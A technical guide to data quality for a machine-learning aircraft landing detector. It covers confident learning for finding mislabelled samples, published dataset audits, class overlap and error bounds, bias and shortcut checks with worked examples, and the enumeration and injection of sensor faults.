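1. Get class probabilities for every sample from a model that did not train on it. Engineers can split the data into four parts, train on three and predict the fourth, and repeat until they have predictions for all four. For the landing detector they should keep each landing in one part, or the model will have trained on nearly identical neighbours.
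2. Set a threshold for each class. For class $j$, this is the average probability of $j$ among the samples labelled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p(j;x)$$

3. Count the samples. For each one, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable if there are several. If that class differs from the label, count the sample as a likely error. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the sample out of the count.
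4. Scale the counts so that they add up to the number of samples with each label. Dividing by the total number of samples then gives an estimated share for each kind of error, such as Landed mislabelled as Landing.
5. Rank the suspects for review. One useful score is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The lowest scores come first.

Here is the method applied to six samples. For simplicity, the model has only two classes, Landing and Landed, so their probabilities add up to 1.

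| Recorded label | Probability of Landing | Probability of Landed | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0.90 | 0.10 | Landing |
| Landing | 0.80 | 0.20 | Landing |
| Landing | 0.10 | 0.90 | **Landed (likely error)** |
| Landed | 0.05 | 0.95 | Landed |
| Landed | 0.15 | 0.85 | Landed |
| Landed | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |

The threshold for Landing is the average of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, which is 0.6. The threshold for Landed is the average of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.6, which is 0.8. The third Landing sample has a probability of 0.9 for Landed, which is above 0.8, so its label is likely wrong. The third Landed sample reaches neither threshold, since its probability is 0.6 for Landed and 0.4 for Landing.

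The method counted two of the three Landed samples, both as correct, and scaling up to three treats the third as correct too. The estimated error rate is therefore one in six. In effect, the method assumes that the samples it could not place have the same error rate as the others with that label.

The separate thresholds stop the method from assigning too many samples to a class about which the model is overconfident. Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. Landing data would probably not meet this condition, because people make more labelling mistakes close to touchdown than on the runway a minute later.

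### Audits of public data sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known data sets of images, text and sound. They showed flagged samples to five people each and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, people confirmed 51% of the flagged labels as wrong, and at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. One photograph correctly labelled "airplane" was flagged even so; it had an unusual view, looking out at the runway from inside the cockpit.

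Some of the labels counted as wrong were ambiguous. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reviewers rejected 2,916 of 50,000 labels, but a majority agreed on the suggested replacement for only 1,428 of these. Other images showed both the labelled object and the suggested one, or neither, or the reviewers disagreed about them.

The 3.3% was a minimum because nobody rechecked the labels that the method had not flagged. Other people have since annotated the same 50,000 ImageNet photographs from scratch. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) reports that 11.1% of the original labels are wrong by that standard, compared with 5.8% in the 2021 audit. The criteria differ, so errors that confident learning missed don't account for the whole gap. The true rate is also uncertain, since an independent re-annotation puts it at 15.7% and the two re-annotations disagree on whether the original label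 is right for 14% of the images.

Guo's main result, which matters to anyone who collects difficult test cases, comes from the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object that no classifier could name, which is the kind of image a tester would want. If the landing team built a test set from the landings that every candidate network got wrong, it might mostly collect labelling mistakes. Deleting all such landings would be just as bad, because some would be real, difficult cases.

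Driving data have more complicated labels because people must find each object and draw a box around it before naming it. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated four data sets and found that missing boxes were the most common fault. Reviewers found that KITTI's original labels omitted 41.5% of visible objects. Much of this was deliberate, as KITTI's creators left objects in some regions unlabelled. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high with at least 80% agreement on the class, the number of missing objects fell from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4% of the original number of labels.

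The new labels still changed which detector looked best. These are the average precision scores on KITTI for four of the six detectors they tested:

| Detector | Original labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | 78.5 | 27.3 |
| YOLOv8 | 74.7 | 26.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 65.3 | 26.7 |
| Grounding DINO | 29.2 | 39.4 |

Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable, which is fair for two of the data sets. On KITTI, however, Grounding DINO moved from fourth place to first. Recall, the share of objects a detector finds, is more directly relevant to safety. RT-DETR's average recall fell from 82.2% to 36.9%.

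Labels can also be wrong in a way that double labelling would probably miss, because two careful labellers could make the same error. Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving*, studied boxes that people or programs had fitted to data from lidar, which measures distance with a rotating laser. A full turn takes about 100 milliseconds, in which a car at 30 metres per second moves 3 metres, so a box that fits the laser points perfectly can be in the wrong place at the label's timestamp. They estimated the correct positions from the laser points and the physics of moving vehicles, and found errors of up to 2.5 metres. Nearby objects, which matter most for avoiding a crash, were affected as much as distant ones.

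To see whether this matters for rankings, they added random errors of similar size to the test labels of a public driving data set. A leading detector's average precision fell by 4.5 points, from 30.5 to 26.0, which is more than its 2.3-point lead over the previous best detector. They did not retest the previous best, so this doesn't show that the ranking would change. The estimate of the errors' size also came from ten recordings with unusually fast traffic, so the effect on the whole data set may be smaller.

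The landing detector could have the same fault. If the video clock runs half a second behind the sensor clock, every label change will be in the wrong place, and the labellers will still agree with each other. Engineers can check for this by comparing when the wheels touch down in the video with when the accelerometer records a jolt. Fixing the clock then corrects the labels for all the landings at once. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, 2025) classifies the types and causes of annotation errors, with the help of six companies and four research institutes. Practitioners said the classification was useful for tracing errors to their causes and reviewing suppliers' work.

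### A model that has learned the errors

The main objection to finding wrong labels with a model is that the model learned from the same labels. If labellers always mark touchdown half a second late, a network will learn the delay and give the late labels a high probability, so confident learning won't flag them. Holding out data doesn't help, because the held-out labels contain the same mistake.

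Good evidence supports the objection. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that networks tend to reproduce the labelling mistakes of a particular data set. The KITTI scores are consistent with this, because the three detectors whose scores fell so far had been tuned to KITTI's original labels and had probably learned to leave out what its labellers left out. Grounding DINO had not been tuned to those labels. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the label errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match those that people recognised.

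Using a different model to check the labels has limited benefit. Guo had two AI models check the labels in ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The models found errors in 4% of the labels, while a person who labelled the images without seeing the original labels found errors in 10%. The problem may grow as more developers use models to produce labels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes this as current practice in large driving data sets, with automated checks to find the mistakes. If the labelling model and the checking model both overlook pedestrians in the dark, the check will not find the missing labels.

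Even label errors that a model could find often go undetected. In their study of KITTI pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found that even the best methods missed up to 66% of the wrong or missing labels. In the later study of four data sets, three specialised methods did worse than listing the unlabelled objects that a detector found in order of its confidence. On KITTI, this list recovered 62% of the errors, and 57% of the items that reviewers would have to check were real errors.

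However, many errors are scattered and inconsistent. If one labeller in 50 presses the wrong key, the model learns the majority's answer and the wrong labels stand out. Confident learning then saves a lot of work. Northcutt and colleagues say that it often cut the number of samples people had to check by as much as 90%. A model is therefore useful for deciding what to check first, but the labels it does not flag can still be wrong.

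To estimate how many errors the model missed, reviewers can recheck a random sample of the unflagged labels. Suppose confident learning flags 300 of 10,000 labels and reviewers confirm 200 errors. They then check 500 of the other 9,700 and find five errors. That suggests about 97 errors among the unflagged labels, so the method found roughly two-thirds of the total. Engineers can also plant known errors to see whether a checker finds them. Reviewers need evidence that doesn't come from the labels, such as the video or the laws of motion. The audits of X-rays and lidar boxes used such evidence to find systematic errors. Deliberate mislabelling is even harder to detect, because an attacker can choose errors that look normal to the model.

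### When both labels are right

Correct labels do not guarantee consistent training data. In Banks and Ashmore's example of a smooth wet landing, reflections cause the altimeter to give a false reading. This sample has the label Landing, but another sample, from an aircraft in steady flight, has almost the same readings and the label In_Air. Both labels are correct, but they train the network to give different outputs for nearly identical inputs.

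Confident learning would probably flag the smooth landing and suggest In_Air. If the team accepted this suggestion, the data would become consistent and the training loss would fall. Test results would look better too if the team relabelled the held-back data in the same way. But the network would have learned to classify an aircraft on the ground as flying.

Banks and Ashmore suggest looking for samples with the same label but very different readings. This would probably pick out the smooth landing, but also every landing that is merely unusual. A more direct check is to find pairs of samples from different landings that have different labels but whose readings differ by no more than the sensors' normal error. The engineers then watch both videos. If a label is wrong, they correct it, and if the definition is vague, they tighten it. If both labels are right, the classes overlap, so the same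 readings can occur in both.

Overlap limits how well any network can do. For each set of readings $x$, the best strategy is to give the answer that is most often true, and the remaining cases are unavoidable errors. The lowest achievable error is the average over all the readings met in use:

$$E^*=\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose out of 1,000 occasions with a certain set of four readings, the aircraft is flying on 970 and has just touched down gently on 30. The best answer is In_Air, which is wrong 3% of the time and misses all 30 touchdowns. More recordings of the same four readings would make the 3% estimate more precise but could not reduce the error. This error is part of the floor $c$ in a learning curve.

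Nobody knows the true probabilities, so engineers have to estimate $E^*$. One method is to predict each sample's label from its nearest neighbour in another landing. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, with two classes and unlimited data, the error rate $R$ of this method puts limits on the lowest achievable error:

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R}}{2}\;\le\;E^*\;\le\;R$$

If 5% of samples have a different label from their nearest neighbour, the lowest achievable error is between 2.6% and 5%. These bounds are approximate when data is limited, because the nearest neighbour may not be close. Wrong labels also distort the estimate, so the team should correct them first.

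Agreement between labellers can't replace this estimate for the detector. People who label photographs work from the same images the network receives, so their disagreements roughly indicate how ambiguous the images are. But people who label landings have the video, so they may agree on every gentle touchdown even though the four readings can't distinguish it from flight.

Once the engineers know that the classes overlap, they need to give the network new information, such as readings from a sensor that detects whether the wheels are turning or from a second altimeter that is less sensitive to wet ground. They may not need new hardware if the network also receives the readings from the previous five seconds, because a height that fell steadily to 1 foot and then jumped to 60 would look different from steady flight. Before choosing, the team can record some gentle landings on wet ground with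 each option and check whether the inputs in the contradictory pairs now differ.

The team could also accept the overlap if the consequences are mild. If a missed touchdown only delays the brakes by a second, the safety case can list the delay as a known limitation. The overlap would be much harder to accept if it left the network unable to distinguish Landed from flight at fifty feet.

Adding a sensor is expensive mainly because the old recordings don't contain its readings, so the team has to fly the landings again. The team should therefore look for contradictory pairs after the first few dozen flights, while changing the sensors is still affordable.

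## Bias and shortcuts

A data set can be biased even if every reading and label in it is correct. Banks and Ashmore ask for unbiased data in their area D2 but don't define bias. A workable definition is a systematic difference between the data and what the system should learn. *Dataset Bias and Coverage*, the documentation of the data-checking software package DataEval, notes that random errors tend to average out in a large data set. Bias shifts the model in one direction however many samples the team collects.

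Selection bias comes from how samples get into the data set. If pilots cancel test flights in strong wind, most recorded landings will be calm. Label bias is labelling error that depends on the conditions. If one person labels all the gravel landings and marks touchdown late, the network may learn to report touchdown late whenever the jolts resemble those of a gravel landing.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data set but not in the world. Suppose the light aircraft that records the landings can't fly below 45 knots, so every slower sample comes from the ground. A network can then learn to treat any airspeed below 45 knots as a sign that the aircraft is on the ground. If the unmanned aircraft can fly at 40 knots, that network may report that it has landed while it is still flying. Selection bias and label bias often create shortcuts, as the choice of the light aircraft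 does in this example.

Banks and Ashmore expect the limited weather during test flights to cause bias, and they warn that a generative tool can amplify it. For example, from 95 calm landings and five gusty ones, the tool might produce 9,500 calm landings and 500 gusty ones. All 500 gusty landings would derive from the same five, even though the count seems sufficient.

### Deliberate imbalance

A data set can differ from ordinary operation without being biased. For example, adding more landings in gusty wind makes the data less representative, but the team wants them because errors in gusts are dangerous. These landings don't distort what the network learns about which readings mean Landed, as long as the data includes the whole approach for each one.

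The imbalance becomes harmful when it makes a condition correlate with a label. If the team adds examples of touchdown in gusts but none of flight in gusts, a gust will predict the label Landing. When the team adds dangerous cases, it should therefore include every label that can occur in them.

### Checks on the data alone

The simplest check is a cross-tabulation, which counts the samples for every combination of a recorded condition and a label. Suppose a team has 100 samples from two recording sites:

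| | Landed | In_Air |
|---|---|---|
| Site A | 40 | 10 |
| Site B | 10 | 40 |

Someone who knows nothing about a sample can guess its label correctly half the time. Someone who knows only the site can be right 80% of the time. Mutual information measures how much knowing a condition $M$ reduces the uncertainty about the label $Y$:

$$I(Y;M)=\sum_{y,m}P(y,m)\log_2\frac{P(y,m)}{P(y)\,P(m)}$$

If site and label were unrelated, each cell would contain a quarter of the samples. The actual shares are 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so

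$$I=2(0.4)\log_2\frac{0.4}{0.25}+2(0.1)\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.25}\approx 0.278\text{ bits}$$

Two equally common labels have 1 bit of uncertainty, so knowing only the site removes 28% of it. To make conditions comparable, DataEval divides the mutual information by the uncertainty of the label or of the condition, whichever is smaller. Both are 1 bit here, so the result is still 0.278.

A diversity index measures how evenly the samples are spread over the $N$ values of one condition. DataEval's default is a rescaled Simpson index, where $p_i$ is the share of samples with value $i$:

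$$d=\frac{1/\sum_i p_i^2-1}{N-1}$$

The index is 0 if all samples have the same value and 1 if they are spread evenly across the values. Each site supplied 50 samples, so the index for the whole table is 1 and does not reveal the problem. Among the Landed samples alone, the sites' shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the index drops to 0.47. Engineers should therefore calculate the index separately for each label.

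checkmaite's *dataeval Bias Tutorial*, which explains how to run these checks, suggests investigating mutual information near or above 0.5 and diversity between 0.1 and 0.4. The two-site data would pass both limits. In a balanced table like this one, mutual information reaches 0.5 only when the site alone gives the right label 89% of the time. DataEval also offers Cramér's $V$, this time as a measure of the association between two variables, with a correction for limited sample sizes. It comes to about 0.6 here, well above the package's default limit of 0.3. The same data can thus pass one check and fail another from the same package, so a team needs its own reasons for the limit it chooses.

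Mutual information can also be high by chance. Suppose the 100 samples came from 25 sites, four from each, and were split evenly between two labels. Even if the labels were shuffled at random, the mutual information would average about 0.21 bits. According to DataEval, its measure does not correct for this. Engineers can shuffle the labels many times and count how often the mutual information exceeds the value for the real labels.

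These checks take little effort and are most important for pooled data sets. For example, *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes a public collection of brain scans in which almost all the images without a tumour come from one source. A table of source against label would show this imbalance immediately.

### Networks that learned the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana. They trained networks on images from Mount Sinai, NIH or both, and kept Indiana for an external test. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia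 above a random one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Trained on | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The large apparent improvement from pooling the data, to 0.931, came from comparisons between patients at different hospitals. Within each hospital system, the pooled network did about as well as the one trained there alone. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Another network identified the hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient helped it identify the hospital, but most regions of an NIH image were enough on their own.

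Label bias probably contributed to the difference in pneumonia rates. The program that labelled Mount Sinai's images from written reports counted a case as pneumonia even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Many of Mount Sinai's patients were also too ill to travel to the radiology department.

To isolate the effect, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. Pneumonia affected 5% of patients in every set, and only the division of cases between the hospitals changed:

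| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on and the worse it did in Indiana. This is good evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict pneumonia, although the Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Among the networks trained on the original, unengineered data, the pooled one had the highest score in Indiana. With that data, the shortcut's clearest effect was to make the internal test result far too optimistic.

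A routine data check might have missed this. The normalised mutual information between hospital and label, calculated from the published counts for Mount Sinai and NIH, is about 0.32, which is below checkmaite's limit of 0.5.

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) worked with breast-screening data from Newfoundland that contained few suspicious cases, so they deliberately added only abnormal cases from two other collections. The AUC on the Newfoundland test images fell from 0.737 to 0.620. A classifier could also identify which collection an image came from almost perfectly, even though the images had all been prepared in the same way.

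Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that the additions drew the model towards recognising the source of an image. Their experiment shows that the additions did harm, but it doesn't establish why. In further tests, all the normal images came from Newfoundland and some of the abnormal ones came from the other collections. A model that relied on the source should have done well on these tests, but the AUC was only about 0.65. A simpler explanation for at least part of the decline is that every training batch contained 20 abnormal images, so the external ones displaced local ones.

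### Checks on the trained model

Banks and Ashmore say that bias is hard to detect in data but that several methods could detect it in the trained algorithm. They cite 2017 work by Tan and colleagues on imitating an opaque model with a transparent one. They don't give a reason for examining the algorithm, but a good one is that training exploits only some of the countless correlations in a data set. Tests of the trained network can show which ones it uses. However, the results apply only to that network, and the team gets them after it has paid for the data.

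Engineers can start by measuring performance for each subgroup, but they have to choose the subgroups carefully. In the two-site example, a network that recognised only the site and gave that site's usual label would be right for 80% of the samples at each site. Accuracy would be the same at both sites, so comparing them would not expose the shortcut. If the team split the results by both site and label, it would find 100% accuracy on the 80 samples with the usual label and 0% on the other 20.

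They can also hide an input, or replace it with the same input from another sample, and measure how much the output changes. If swapping the altimeter reading hardly ever changes the detector's output, the network is not using height. Swapping keeps each value realistic, though the combination of values may be impossible.

A third method is to train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the recording site from the network's internal features. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) evaluates ten models for microscope images of tissue. Probes identified the medical centre with 93–99% accuracy from the features of nine of them. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) compares how strongly the cancer type and the medical centre affect which images a model treats as similar. The cancer type had the stronger effect in only one model.

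Probe results are easy to misread. *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining* (Rahbar, 2026) used probes to predict the scanning site from the features of brain-scan models, with data from 546 people at six sites. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, a trained model's deepest features scored 0.948, those of an untrained copy with random weights scored 0.956, and the raw scan, shrunk to 12 × 12 × 12 values, scored 0.95. Because the site could be predicted just as well without training, the trained model's high score is not evidence of what it had learned. Rahbar recommends reporting both the untrained-model and raw-input controls with every probe. The raw-input control is also useful before training. For example, the landing team could try to predict the strip from the four readings alone.

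Even a well-controlled probe shows only that information about the site is available. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) give this warning about their own detectors, which look for traces of attributes such as age or sex in a model's features. They tested 12 detectors on artificial features with a known shortcut. Three raised an alarm even when there was no shortcut, and four never raised one. Requiring seven of the 12 to agree removed the false alarms, but this rule would miss the weakest shortcut, which only five detectors reacted to.

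### Planners that hardly used the cameras

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, examined systems that plan a car's path for the next three seconds. The systems learn to imitate human drivers in nuScenes, a public data set in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. Li and colleagues built a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration and heading, plus a driving command, without camera images, and compared it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD.

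| Planner | Inputs | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Cameras | 1.03 m | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.46 m | 1.59% |
| VAD | Cameras | 1.25 m | 3.82% |
| VAD | Cameras and own motion | 0.37 m | 2.47% |
| Small network | Own motion | 0.35 m | 2.93% |

The network without cameras scored best of these on the usual distance measure. Li and colleagues then gave the full VAD planner blank images. It could no longer detect anything around the car, but its planned paths hardly changed. When they set the recorded speed to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd. The fault was that the data contained too few situations in which a planner needed the camera images, and the kerb measure that Li and colleagues introduced exposed some of the resulting risk. Removing the speed from the data would be the wrong remedy, because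 a planner should use the car's speed.

*Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open problem in such systems. *CausalVAD* (2026) repeats the test with false speeds on a newer planner, but the result is hard to interpret because the paper applies conflicting criteria. The paper argues that a sound model should become less certain or make larger errors when the speed contradicts other inputs, but then counts the planner's robustness as a success. Engineers should decide what counts as a pass before they run the test.

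A drone experiment shows that a good score on recorded data can mislead. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a network to fly through simulated forests by imitating an expert planner over about 5.5 million frames. Its median error on held-back frames was 0.02 metres per second, but it failed all 60 test missions. When Lee swapped the network's inputs one at a time, swapping the previous command changed the output by 0.85 metres per second, while swapping the image or the destination changed it by 0.01. The network had learned to repeat the last command, which on the expert's flights was nearly always close to the next one.

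Removing the previous command didn't help, because the network copied the measured velocity instead. Lee then let the network fly and had the expert label the situations it reached. The best of these networks completed 21.1% of missions, and they still copied the previous command on the expert's frames. These are one author's simulation results with one training run per method, but the swap test is easy to run and the gap between the inputs is very large. Before training, a team could also check how well a trivial rule such as "repeat the last command" predicts the labels.

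### A correlation that will change

If the operator's rules forbid flying the unmanned aircraft below 45 knots, any lower airspeed means the aircraft is on the ground, both in the recordings and on real flights. Representative data will contain this correlation, and it will hold in test landings. If the operator later fits larger flaps and lowers the limit to 38 knots, a network that relies on airspeed may report landings during slow approaches, even though the network and its data haven't changed.

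Whether the data were biased depends on what the system was supposed to learn. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes the 45-knot minimum, the data match it, and the mistake was to use the detector outside its ODD. If the ODD has no minimum speed, it includes slow flight, and data without slow flight are biased. Engineers cannot settle this from the data. They have to find out what causes the correlation and who could change it. The jolt at touchdown comes from physics, but the speed limit comes from a rule that the operator can quickly change.

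The team could record the limit as an assumption in the safety case, so that changing it triggers a new check. It could also add synthetic slow flights labelled In_Air, so that airspeed alone no longer predicts the label. The network would then lose a cue that is reliable today and might make more errors elsewhere. Adding these flights is probably still worthwhile for this detector, because a false "Landed" in the air could destroy the aircraft, and people forget to report changes to the limit.

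A correlation can also be useless even if it never changes. Zech and colleagues give the example of chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A model that detects the tubes may score well at every hospital but miss untreated patients.

### Factors that nobody recorded

A table can include only conditions that were recorded. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). Zech and colleagues discovered only later, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

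People may not be able to see the cue. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which networks predicted patients' race from medical images when experts could see no sign of it. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* adds that sensor wear, software updates and maintenance can become correlated with the labels, especially when researchers record one group after another. If the landing team records flight in spring and touchdowns in autumn, a model could use the accelerometer's drift to tell them apart. Recording both in every session avoids this. The team should also log the date, serial numbers and software versions, which takes little effort and lets analysts tabulate them later.

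Other methods search for subgroups that nobody has defined in advance. Cajas and colleagues mention two, GEORGE and Domino, which group samples by their features to find groups with systematic errors. For the detector, engineers could group held-back landings this way, calculate the error rate in each group, and watch the videos from the worst ones. They might notice that all the landings in one group were on a slope, and add slope to the list of conditions.

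A group can have a high error rate by chance. If a network gets a random 5% of landings wrong, and a program sorts 1,000 landings into 40 groups of 25, there is about a one in four chance that at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Engineers should therefore confirm a suspected weakness on new landings before they act on it.

A search based on errors also needs samples that contradict the shortcut. The two-site table has 20 of them, and a network that relied on the site would get them wrong. If all 50 landing samples had come from site A and all 50 flight samples from site B, that network would make no errors on held-back data with the same split, so the search would find nothing. To reveal the shortcut, the team would have to record some flight at site A and some landings at site B.

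## Data for faults and rare conditions

A team can usually fill a gap in data on ordinary conditions by flying more landings, but recorded flights seldom include instrument failures. In their area D5, Banks and Ashmore ask for data that address both normal and robustness behaviour. Normal behaviour is what the system does when its inputs are valid and within their stated ranges, and robustness behaviour is what it does when they aren't. A system whose requirements cover only the normal range may become unsafe in abnormal conditions.

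### Three kinds of unusual input

| Input | Example for the landing detector | Right output |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but valid | A hard touchdown on wet gravel in a 15-knot crosswind | The true state, as reliably as in any other landing |
| Faulty | The altimeter reads 100 feet while the wheels are on the ground | The true state if the other readings determine it, otherwise a warning or the less dangerous answer |
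| Outside the ODD | A landing on snow, when the ODD allows only grass, gravel and packed earth | A warning not to rely on the detector |

The British standards body BSI distinguishes two kinds of rare but valid input. BSI's *Edge case* (2022) defines an edge case as a single rare but plausible value, such as a very strong crosswind. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) defines a corner case as a combination of such values.

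The detector's only outputs are the four flight states, so the team has to add a fifth output or build a separate monitor to give a warning. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a driverless train could switch to a safe state when it meets a novel situation. A train can stop, but an aircraft on approach can't, and an aircraft that has landed needs its brakes, so no single default output is safe for the detector in every case.

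A monitor that rejects anything unlike the training data will also reject some valid landings. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, treat inputs inside the operational design domain (ODD) but outside the data's distribution as a data defect, and the remedy is to collect more such inputs.

Engineers also have to decide what a model should do just outside the ODD. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) trained two networks to find runways in synthetic images. The first learned to mark runways only when the aircraft was inside the approach limits, but it still found 4,632 of the 8,178 test runways just beyond those limits. The second learned to mark runways in both cases and found 7,808. Its average precision on runways inside the limits was lower (0.627 against 0.697), but that score counts every detection just outside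 the limits as a mistake. Without this penalty, the second network scored slightly higher (0.698 against 0.688).

### Counting the faults

Banks and Ashmore name three ways for a sensor to fail. It can give a credible but wrong reading, an incredible one, or none at all. With four inputs, that makes 4 × 3 = 12 single-fault cases. Two inputs can fail together in six pairs, each with 3 × 3 combinations of faults, which makes 54 double-fault cases. In general, $k$ of the four inputs can fail in

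$$\binom{4}{k}3^k$$

ways. Each case can occur in any of the four flight states:

| Inputs that fail | Fault cases | With four flight states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 |
| 2 | 54 | 216 |
| 3 | 108 | 432 |
| 4 | 81 | 324 |

The false height of 100 feet in Banks and Ashmore's example is a fair case to train for at touchdown, because the jolt, the deceleration and the falling airspeed all contradict it. A minute later the aircraft has stopped and the jolt is over. The same fault then looks exactly like a different one:

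| Situation | Height | Airspeed | Both accelerations | Right output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped on the ground, altimeter stuck at 100 feet | 100 | 0 | 0 | Landed |
| Descending steadily through 100 feet, airspeed tube blocked | 100 | 0 | 0 | On_Approach |

No amount of training data can teach the network to get both situations right with these faults, because without the faults they differ in only two readings, height and airspeed. Correcting any one credible false reading requires at least three readings to differ between every two situations with different labels. When one reading is missing, a difference in two is enough, because it is clear which input to ignore.

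The team should therefore use ordinary code to mark impossible readings as missing before the network receives them. That leaves two fault types, with 8 single-fault and 24 double-fault cases. The code mustn't replace a missing height with 0, which would suggest a touchdown. EASA's concept paper on machine learning lists filling in missing values, generally with the mean, as an ordinary step in preparing data, but here that would replace an obviously faulty reading with a believable but wrong one.

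The readings from the previous few seconds would help with credible faults, as they would with gentle touchdowns. Where doubt remains, the team can set the loss function to penalize a false "Landed" more heavily than a missed landing. The team should keep the true labels, so that the test results still include the landings that the detector misses.

### Where to stop

Each fault can also vary in size and start at any time, so the list of cases has no natural end. Banks and Ashmore call for a conscious decision about how much failure the system should handle. They find it reasonable to expect one failed input and unreasonable to expect three at once, but they don't discuss two. A hazard analysis can support this decision by examining what can go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do.

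For example, suppose each of the detector's three instruments fails once in 10,000 landings, and the safety case allows one dangerous error in 10 million. At least one instrument then fails in about 3 of every 10,000 landings, which is far too often to ignore. If failures are independent, two instruments fail together in about 3 of every 100 million landings, so the team could leave those cases out and record the reason.

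However, assuming that the sensors fail independently is risky, because heavy rain might disturb the laser altimeter and block the airspeed tube at the same time. If one in 1,000 altimeter failures coincided with an airspeed failure, these joint failures alone would use up the whole tolerance.

Counting inputs instead of instruments is also misleading. The inertial navigation system supplies both accelerations, so 9 of the 54 double-fault cases can each result from a single failure there. Failure of a shared power supply could remove all four inputs at once. Banks and Ashmore's limit is sensible only for inputs that fail separately.

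For road vehicles, ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. In Borg and colleagues' summary of ISO 21448, analysts first judge the consequences of each risk. If these are unacceptable, they look for the conditions that trigger the risk and ask whether the system would respond acceptably. If it wouldn't, they change the function and its requirements. Testers then check the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is small enough. The landing team needs both kinds of analysis, the first for the stuck altimeter and the second for the touchdown too gentle to register.

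The analysis should also influence the proportions of the data. If the team makes 400 samples of a stopped aircraft with a stuck altimeter and 40 of a descending one with a blocked airspeed tube, the network will learn that the altimeter is at fault ten times out of eleven. The ratio in the instruments' failure records may be very different.

### Making the data

Real fault data are scarce, even in collections dedicated to faults. *A Unified Statistical Framework for Multicopter Propeller Damage Diagnosis* (2026) notes that most of RFlyMAD, a public collection of drone faults, comes from simulation, some of it with real hardware connected. It also notes that most evaluations on real flights use hovering or short missions.

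**Fault injection** means putting a known fault into a working system or its data. An engineer might take a recorded landing and replace the height with 100 feet from two seconds before touchdown onward. The labels remain correct if the false reading wouldn't have affected the flight, because the aircraft's true state is then unchanged. But if the unmanned aircraft uses its altimeter to decide when to raise its nose before touchdown, a stuck reading could cause a very hard landing, while the edited recording would still show a normal one. In that case, it's better to inject the fault into a simulation, where the autopilot can react to it.

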